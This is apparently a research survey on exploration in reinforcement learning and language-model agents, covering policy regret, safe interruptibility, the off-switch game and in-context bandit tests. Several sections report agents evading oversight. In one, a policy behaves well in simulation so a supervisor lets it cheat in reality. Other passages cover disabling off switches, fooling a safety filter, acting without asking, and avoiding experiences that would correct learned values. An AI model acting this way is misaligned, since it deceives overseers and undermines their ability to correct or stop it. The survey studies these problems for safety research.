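No agent can guarantee low policy regret against an overseer with unlimited memory. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the overseer dislikes one particular first action and withholds all reward forever after seeing it. Any other first action would have earned full reward in every later round, but the agent cannot know which action to avoid. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) gives a lower bound for two options and T rounds. For every learner that starts without knowing which environment it is in, there is an environment where its expected policy regret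 is at least (T − 1)/2, even though its ordinary regret can be zero.

If the overseer remembers only the last m actions, the agent can do better by repeating each action. Arora and colleagues have an ordinary bandit algorithm repeat each action for a batch of rounds, then learn only from the batch's average reward. After the first m rounds of a batch, the overseer remembers only the current action, so the remaining rounds show how the overseer would react if the agent always took that action.

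For k actions, the main term of the resulting bound on policy regret is

(m + 1) × (7k ln k)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

With two actions, a million rounds and a memory of five rounds, this is about 128,000, or 0.13 per round. The agent holds each action for about 47 rounds, so it keeps doing something that annoys the overseer long after a person would have stopped. The guarantee depends on the overseer eventually forgetting, so it doesn't cover an owner who switches the robot off for good.

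Being easy to predict can also increase an algorithm's losses. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent who copies the calculations of EXP3, a randomised bandit algorithm, and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. With two arms, EXP3 ends up choosing evenly between them and loses about 0.5 per round, whereas always pulling the same arm would have led to a far smaller loss.

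*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to environments with several states. In its model, the other party sees the agent's policy before each episode and chooses a response. A limit on the other party's memory is no longer enough for efficient learning. Even if the other party reacts only to the current policy, and always by the same rule, regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes for about A^(HS) episodes, where A is the number of actions, H the length of an episode and S the number of states. This is 1,024 episodes for the two-room robot, and about 10¹²⁰ for an environment with 20 states, 4 actions and ten-step episodes.

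Two nearly identical policies could get completely different reactions, so the agent might have to test every policy separately. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add the condition that similar behaviour gets similar responses. They also assume that the responses depend on a limited memory and follow a fixed rule, and prove that policy regret then grows only like √T. So an overseer who wants an agent to learn their limits should be consistent as well as forgiving.

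### Learning while someone interrupts

So far, the robot has counted its owner's reaction as a consequence of its own action, which a designer may not want. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interventions as part of the task, fetching boxes averages at most 0.5 and it learns to stay indoors. In other cases, it might learn to disable the shutdown button.

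"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour. During the interruption, the agent follows a different policy, such as standing still. The paper defines an agent as safely interruptible if it still learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Sarsa, like Q-learning, estimates the value of each action directly. After every step, both algorithms move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

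Q-learning target = reward + γ × the highest estimate in the next state

Sarsa target = reward + γ × the estimate for the action actually taken next

If the overseer forces the next action, that affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and ordinary Sarsa isn't. In their example, an agent can earn 1 per step in a place where the overseer sometimes forces it to take an action worth 0, or 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it. With γ at 0.5, the first place is worth 2 without interruptions and the second is worth 1.8. If the overseer interrupts at least half the time, the first is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the second, while Q-learning still prefers the first. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

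These results require the agent to ignore the button sometimes, because frequent interruptions could stop it from ever trying some actions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is sufficient to ignore a press at step t with probability c/ln t, where the designer sets c between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the agent still ignores about 7 percent of presses after a million steps. The theorems for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover permanent shutdown.

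A larger limitation is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the designer has already specified the right reward. An interruption then contains no information about the task, and the agent loses nothing by not learning from it. If the owner stops the robot because the study is private, a safely interruptible robot won't learn to stay out, so the owner will have to stop it again the next day.

Orseau and Armstrong don't analyse UCRL2 or PSRL, but the same distinction should apply to both algorithms. Both estimate what follows each action in each state. If their records contain the action that the overseer forced, the interruption doesn't affect their estimates for the action they had intended, and they plan as if nobody will intervene. If the records contain the intended action followed by a shutdown, they learn to expect and avoid shutdowns. The designer's choice of what to record may therefore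 matter more than whether the agent uses optimism or posterior sampling.

### How agents get around supervision

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this to any case where the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. Their modified-action MDP adds a rule to an MDP that gives the probability of each executed action, based on the agent's policy and the current state. The rule could describe a supervisor who blocks certain actions, or a robot with a damaged arm.

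They tested four algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent first chooses between a simulation and the real world, and gets the opposite of its choice 10 percent of the time. It can then complete the task honestly, which earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit the flaw, which earns 1 more. If the agent enters the real world, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the attempt and the agent receives a reward of −3.

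"Virtual Sarsa" in the table draws the next action from the agent's own policy, and "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that was executed. Evolution strategies change the policy as a whole and keep the changes that increase total reward. The average rewards follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
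| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm settled on a single policy, which was the same in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which is to behave well in the simulation so that the supervisor lets the agent cheat in reality. Working honestly in both places would have earned an average reward of 1.8. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid supervision by staying in the simulation. It accounts for what the supervisor will do at later steps but not at the current one, so it never learns to disguise its policy.

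Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four despite earning the least, because the supervisor can see from their repeated failures that something is wrong with the reward. They also mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

An algorithm that ignores modifications to its actions can fail to avoid harmful ones. In a second test, an agent could disable its off switch. In a third, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite. An algorithm could leave the switch alone and also avoid the whisky only if the designer specified which changes to its actions came from a supervisor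 and which were damage to the agent.

### The value of leaving the switch alone

An agent that ignores interruptions has no reason to prevent or welcome them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for a reason for an agent to welcome them. In their model, a robot tries to do whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It considers an action with utility U to the person, who knows U. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

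The value of deferring to the person, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs and p(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to tidy its owner's desk. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the owner will like this (U = 1) and a 30 percent chance that tidying will ruin their system of papers (U = −2). Tidying at once is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 on average. An owner who never makes mistakes would approve only when U is 1, so waiting for approval is worth 0.7 on average. The value of deferring is therefore 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, which is the average harm that the owner's veto prevents.

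The owner's decision is useful to the robot because it depends on U. If the owner approved 70 percent of proposals regardless of their merits, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the robot would do better to tidy at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, when the robot models the person as an ordinary part of the environment, with a fixed chance of pressing the switch, deferring is never better than both alternatives.

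### People who make mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) − 0.6 × e = 0.7 − 1.3e,

which is more than 0.1 as long as e is below 46 percent. An uncertain robot should therefore defer even to a quite unreliable owner. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the owner will like the tidying, acting at once is worth 0.97 and waiting is worth 0.99 − 1.01e. It should now wait only if the owner errs less than about 2 percent of the time.

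Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which the person rarely makes mistakes that matter a lot. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of deferring is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random. The first term increases with uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error.

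A designer can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

"The Off-Switch Game" also points out that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, find out whether the action is good, and then decide whether to take it. An exploring agent always has another source, because it can try the action.

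### What happens when the agent assumes one utility

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't discuss optimism or posterior sampling, so what follows is a deduction from these results. Both methods choose an action by planning in a single possible world. If that world includes the owner's preferences, it contains one value of U and one probability of approval. The agent then expects to learn nothing from the owner's decision that it doesn't already assume, so it has no reason to defer.

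Suppose the owner errs 10 percent of the time and the robot knows it. An optimistic robot assumes that U is 1. In that world, tidying at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9, so the robot tidies. A posterior-sampling robot does the same when it draws U = 1. When it draws −2, waiting is worth −0.2 because the owner might wrongly approve, so it switches itself off instead of waiting. Averaged over the robot's original beliefs, the optimistic robot's choice is worth 0.1 and the posterior-sampling robot's is worth 0.07. A robot that used all its beliefs would wait, which is worth 0.57.

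If the robot assumes that the owner never errs, waiting is exactly as good as the better alternative, and the robot might wait if its designer breaks ties that way. With even a slight disadvantage to waiting, it would choose the alternative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove similarly that, for a robot that is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that, when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

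An agent that plans as if it already knew how its overseers will react assigns no value to finding out. This problem is less serious if the agent can repeat the choice and learn from the results, but later learning does not help if the first mistake is the one that matters. A designer could avoid the problem by having the agent use its full posterior to decide whether to defer to its overseers, and use posterior sampling or optimism only for choices they have already approved.

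### When the overseer sees less than the agent

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the proposal. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and show that a robot may then do better by acting without permission, even if the person is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome as the robot.

In the paper's example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

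| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the user should still refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other arrangement does as well. Not asking about old code helps because the user can then infer from a question that the code is new.

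Garber and colleagues show that telling the overseer more, or allowing a limited amount of communication, can make the assistant defer less, even though always deferring is among the best arrangements when the overseer knows everything the assistant knows. They assume a single decision and an overseer who can be consulted without penalty, and they leave repeated interactions to future work.

An overseer may reasonably prefer the arrangement worth 1. It gives up some reward, but they can be sure that nothing runs without their approval. The value of 1.75 depends on the assistant having the right payoffs, which the overseer may not be able to check.

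### Overseers who learn

People also change how they react as they learn what an agent does. An owner may become more relaxed after a month without accidents, or stricter after one broken glass. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest guarantee, for a person and an assistant that both learn over T rounds. In each round, the person sees their own current preference and acts. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

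The person and the assistant are together guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a term that grows roughly like T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly. If the person and the assistant each have two actions, the subtracted term after a million rounds is about 1.8 million, leaving out a constant factor. This is more than the best possible reward of one million, so the bound guarantees nothing until much later.

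In the proof, both the person and the assistant are learners. The person changes their policy only rarely, and the assistant has to adapt quickly when they do. The work on policy regret leads to similar advice for overseers, which is to change their rules rarely, since an agent can keep up with someone whose rules are stable for long periods.

The guarantee doesn't apply to many real overseers, because it requires the person to follow an algorithm from the paper and to share the assistant's reward. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. This excludes an owner who comes to dislike the shortcut because the robot keeps using it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that when preferences do respond to the assistant, there are fundamental limits to what it can learn.

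No published guarantee for optimism or posterior sampling seems to cover overseers who learn freely from the agent's behaviour. A fully general guarantee is impossible, since Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that an agent can't learn efficiently against every opponent whose way of responding changes over time, even one that doesn't remember what the agent did before. Any useful guarantee will therefore need assumptions about how people change their minds, and an agent can't safely test those assumptions on an overseer who might switch it off for good.

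## Do today's neural and language-model agents explore in these ways?

Most of today's agents do not run UCRL2, PSRL or anything equivalent. Some neural-network agents use rough substitutes for a confidence set or a posterior. Language-model agents explore mostly through the randomness of the text they generate, and in simple tests many of them settle on one option too soon.

### Why large networks need substitutes

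UCRL2 and PSRL keep a record for each combination of state and action. A robot with a camera can't do this, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Even with only 100 black or white pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, so nearly every count would stay at zero. The robot instead uses a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, to estimate the value of a new image from similar ones in the network's training data.

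In a neural network, learning about one image changes the estimates for many others, so there is no obvious count of tries for calculating a margin of error. A posterior would have to cover every combination of possibly billions of weights, and nobody knows how to calculate it exactly. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, O’Donoghue (2023) calls accurate uncertainty estimates for deep networks a "holy grail" and considers full Thompson sampling intractable in all but the simplest problems. PSRL would also have to find the best policy for each sampled world, which is itself hard.

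### Ensembles and novelty bonuses

A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Their estimates tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. Suppose five networks give two actions the following values.

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
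| Unfamiliar action | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The networks' estimates average 0.5 for both actions. An optimistic agent that adds one standard deviation values the familiar action at 0.56 and the unfamiliar one at 0.80, so it tries the unfamiliar one. To imitate posterior sampling, an agent picks one network at random and follows it for a whole episode. It tries the unfamiliar action when it picks network 2 or 4, which happens 40 percent of the time. Researchers call this method randomised value functions, because the agent samples estimates of value instead of sampling a model of the world and planning in it.

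An ensemble of five networks represents only five hypotheses, so if all five underestimate an action's value, sampling another of them doesn't help. Designers can make this less likely by adding a different fixed random function to each network's output. Training cancels out these functions where there are data, but elsewhere the networks' outputs continue to differ.

A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In random network distillation (RND), one network has fixed random weights and a second learns to predict the first network's output. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar inputs, and the agent receives it as extra reward. This bonus resembles UCB1's, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than uncertainty about reward, so a cleaning robot could earn it for looking at a new wallpaper pattern.

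O'Donoghue compared several methods on DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row per step and must go right every time to reach the reward. With 50 rows, random choices succeed about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. A standard method without deliberate exploration could not solve grids of more than about 14 rows within 100,000 episodes. Adding a bonus for disagreement within an ensemble raised the limit to about 50 rows. Bootstrapped DQN, which uses randomised value functions, had a similar limit. O'Donoghue's optimistic method, ERSAC, solved grids of 100 rows. With a million episodes, it reached the reward in 99 out of 100 runs on a 250-row grid.

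ERSAC assumes that each action's reward is

average reward + σ² / (2τ),

where σ measures the ensemble's disagreement and the algorithm adjusts τ as it learns. If the agent could solve the resulting optimisation problem exactly, its Bayesian regret would grow like √(SAT). A network that can only approximate the right policy adds up to εT, where ε is the error per step. With 80 state-action pairs and ε at 0.01, the two terms are of similar size after a million steps, at about 8,900 and 10,000. After 100 million steps they are 89,000 and a million, so the approximation error dominates. The practical version of ERSAC improves its networks gradually instead of solving the problem, and O'Donoghue says that it has no known regret guarantee.

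Optimism can also go badly wrong in a neural network, because the network learns partly from its own estimates and may amplify an overestimate. An algorithm from 2019 avoids this by using optimism only to choose what to try. Microsoft Research's *Optimistic Actor Critic avoids the pitfalls of greedy exploration in reinforcement learning* explains that the agent still updates its main policy using a cautious estimate. The agent also keeps its exploratory policy close to the main one, which limits how unusual its experiments can be but doesn't make them safe.

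O'Donoghue notes that before 2025, some of the best-known successes of deep reinforcement learning relied on small random variations in behaviour or on large amounts of human data. Much of the research has since moved to language models, which start with knowledge from their training text. Ensembles and novelty bonuses are now mostly optional additions to language-model training.

### Language models in bandit tasks

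A designer can turn a language model into a bandit agent by describing the arms and past rewards in its prompt and asking it to choose an arm. The model's weights don't change during the task, so any exploration has to come from how it responds to the prompt.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way. In their main task, one of five buttons paid out 60 percent of the time and each of the others paid out 40 percent of the time. They varied the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, with 10 or 20 runs for each combination.

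The only combination that worked well was GPT-4 at temperature 0 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results, and an instruction to reason in writing before answering. In a longer test of 200 rounds, Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted the runs in which an agent never chose the best button in the second half.

| Agent | Runs that never chose the best button in the second half |
|---|---|
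| Thompson sampling | 0% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Greedy | 47% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 3% |
| GPT-4, same prompt without the summary | 12% |

The GPT-4 figures come from 40 runs each, so they represent one failed run and five failed runs. With the most basic prompt, more than 60 percent of GPT-4's 500-round runs failed in this way. When the prompt asked for probabilities rather than a single choice, GPT-4 had the opposite problem and kept pressing all the buttons about equally often instead of settling on the best one.

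Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes of poor exploration in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. They gave each model 64 ten-armed bandits, with 50 rounds on each. The smallest model tried 40 percent of the arms on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. The models tried almost no new arms after the tenth round. When they did not write out their reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even when that action gave low rewards.

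They then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. The model identified the right arm in 87 percent of its calculations. But after a correct calculation, it chose that arm only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases (64 percent according to the paper's introduction), it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. An overseer who read the model's correct reasoning would therefore usually have predicted the wrong action.

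When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model on rewards from bandits, it tried more arms and its regret fell. An extra reward of 1 each time it tried a new arm raised the share of arms it tried from about 50 to 70 percent. A model that instead learned to copy 32,000 runs of UCB had about the same regret as UCB. Without such training, the largest model didn't collect enough information on its own, but it could use information well enough to come close to UCB when it started with one result from every arm.

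Language models had similar problems in other tasks tested in 2026. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model had to delegate work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, UCB mostly chose the better agent. The language models usually committed to one agent within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. Their behaviour was therefore hard to predict from one run to the next, like that of the greedy agent with two arms.

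*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple explore-then-exploit strategies beat language models on every task tested. In a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, models often found a small peak early and spent most of their remaining tries near it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.1-Thinking on a navigation task in which it could see only part of its surroundings. The model retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already found.

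More exploration isn't always useful either. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), models explored three text environments for up to 100 steps without a task, and a separate small model then used what they found. Poor exploration sometimes made the small model less successful than no exploration.

Many of the models in these tests are small or have since been superseded, so the strongest current systems may do better. A bandit problem written as text also tests abilities other than exploration. *DORA Explorer* (2026) points out that a language model can give an invalid answer, which UCB and Thompson sampling cannot do.

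### Posterior sampling in plain English

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) use language models to carry out the steps of PSRL, rather than relying on a language model to explore well by itself. The agent's beliefs are a written description of what it knows and how uncertain it is. Before each episode, one model reads the description and writes a plausible version of the world. Another chooses the best actions for that version, and a third revises the description when the episode ends.

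On the same kind of five-armed bandit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, this agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 rounds, but only when the temperature of its sampling model, a setting that ordinary Thompson sampling does not have, was 1.2. At temperatures of 1 or below, many runs became greedy.

Arumugam and Griffiths also tested the agent on a three-state version of RiverSwim. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the agent couldn't keep its written records accurate, and its regret grew at a constant rate. With the stronger o1-mini, its regret was about as low as ordinary PSRL's. Planning problems returned when the researchers made the river longer.

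The method's advantage is that it can handle tasks with no table of states. In Wordle, where the player has six attempts to find a five-letter word, the agent sampled a possible word, tried it and revised its beliefs. It had lower regret than three other designs for language-model agents, although none of its prompts included an instruction to explore. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) cites these results as evidence that established algorithms can be good templates for new agents.

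The prior can still be wrong. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o listed possible causes of a customer's problem, and the agent used this list as its prior. Sometimes the true cause wasn't on the list. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included it, the agent did far better than the other designs.

PSRL's regret bounds don't cover this agent because they assume sampling from a true posterior, and Arumugam and Griffiths acknowledge that a written summary is not one. But an overseer could read the sampled hypothesis before the episode starts, which might make the agent's behaviour easier to foresee. This would help only if the model choosing the actions followed the hypothesis, and the gap that Schmied and colleagues found gives some reason to doubt that it would.

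### How reasoning models explore during training

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the most common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets

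credit = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation + a small constant).

Training then makes answers with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one gets a credit of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

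GRPO explores by randomly sampling answers from the model. It has no equivalent of UCB1's bonus, so it tries an approach only as often as the model already tends to produce it. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only about 1.6 percent of the time.

Training can also reduce this randomness. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising average reward can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output. *LAD* (2026) describes several studies in which entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, collapsed early in training. Some developers therefore reward entropy directly. According to O'Donoghue, this encourages only small random variations, which are not enough when success requires a long series of unusual choices. Written reasoning may help a model stick to one approach throughout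 an answer, much as PSRL keeps one sample for a whole episode.

GRPO also tends to favour whichever correct method is already common. Suppose a group contains six correct answers by one method, one correct answer by another and one wrong answer. Each correct answer gets equal credit, so the common method gets six times as much in total as the other. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) adjusts the credit according to how unlikely each answer is under the model, so that rare correct methods remain available. The paper reports higher accuracy and a wider range of solved problems.

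Other developers add novelty bonuses. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct answers that differ from one another and restarts some attempts from promising intermediate steps. On six mathematics benchmarks, a small model trained this way scored about 5 points higher on single attempts than the same model trained with GRPO. The share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts was also about 7 points higher.

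*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found that adding an RND bonus to the reward for correct mathematics made a model's answers more varied but damaged its general knowledge. The paper proposes training two copies of the model, one of which explores with the bonus. The other learns from the first copy's successful attempts and then trains on correctness alone. Optimistic Actor Critic uses a similar separation, since the optimistic estimate affects what the agent tries but not how it evaluates the results.

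The regret bounds for UCB1, UCRL2 and PSRL don't apply to this kind of training. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) justifies a bonus for rarely visited states by citing the theorem that UCB's regret grows only logarithmically. But that theorem is about bandits, and UCB1 starts by pulling every arm once. If each answer counts as an arm, a language model has far too many to try. With 50,000 words or word fragments to choose from at each position, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of length 100. The bonus may still be useful, but the theorem doesn't limit how much reward the model loses.

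### Do an agent's own values steer what it explores?

A reasoning model's existing tendencies affect which answers it samples, and therefore what it learns next. Researchers disagree about whether an agent might use this influence over its own learning to protect its values.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents trained by methods like GRPO probably won't come to value reward above everything else. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume the agent tries everything. Turner points out that real agents won't, because trying everything would soon destroy them, as in the staircase example.

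Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to deal with the rubbish. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it may also realise that this would train it to care about the button instead of rubbish. On Turner's account, because the robot already cares about rubbish, it would then choose not to explore pressing the button, and so keep its values as they are.

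This argument works best if reward and task success rarely differ in the situations the agent meets. If they often differ slightly, the agent will come across the differences without looking for them. For example, a model trained on human ratings might often score a little higher by flattering the rater, and random sampling will produce some flattering answers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* raises the further difficulty that a simple training method may produce a network that has itself learned to plan for reward. Whether this happens depends on the system, its environment and the amount of training.

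The experiments support a weaker claim, that training affects how much an agent explores. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes agents' poor knowledge of their surroundings mainly to a lack of incentive to explore, since developers usually train them to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. In the study by Schmied and colleagues, an extra reward for trying new arms increased exploration. Neither study tested whether an agent would avoid an experience because it might change its values. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in a July 2026 incident seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand their evaluation's scorer, but this is not evidence about optimism or posterior sampling.

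If agents can protect their values by choosing what to explore, this could help or hinder their overseers. A robot that cares about rubbish would avoid the reward button, but a robot that had learned the wrong values could also avoid situations in which its overseer would correct those values.
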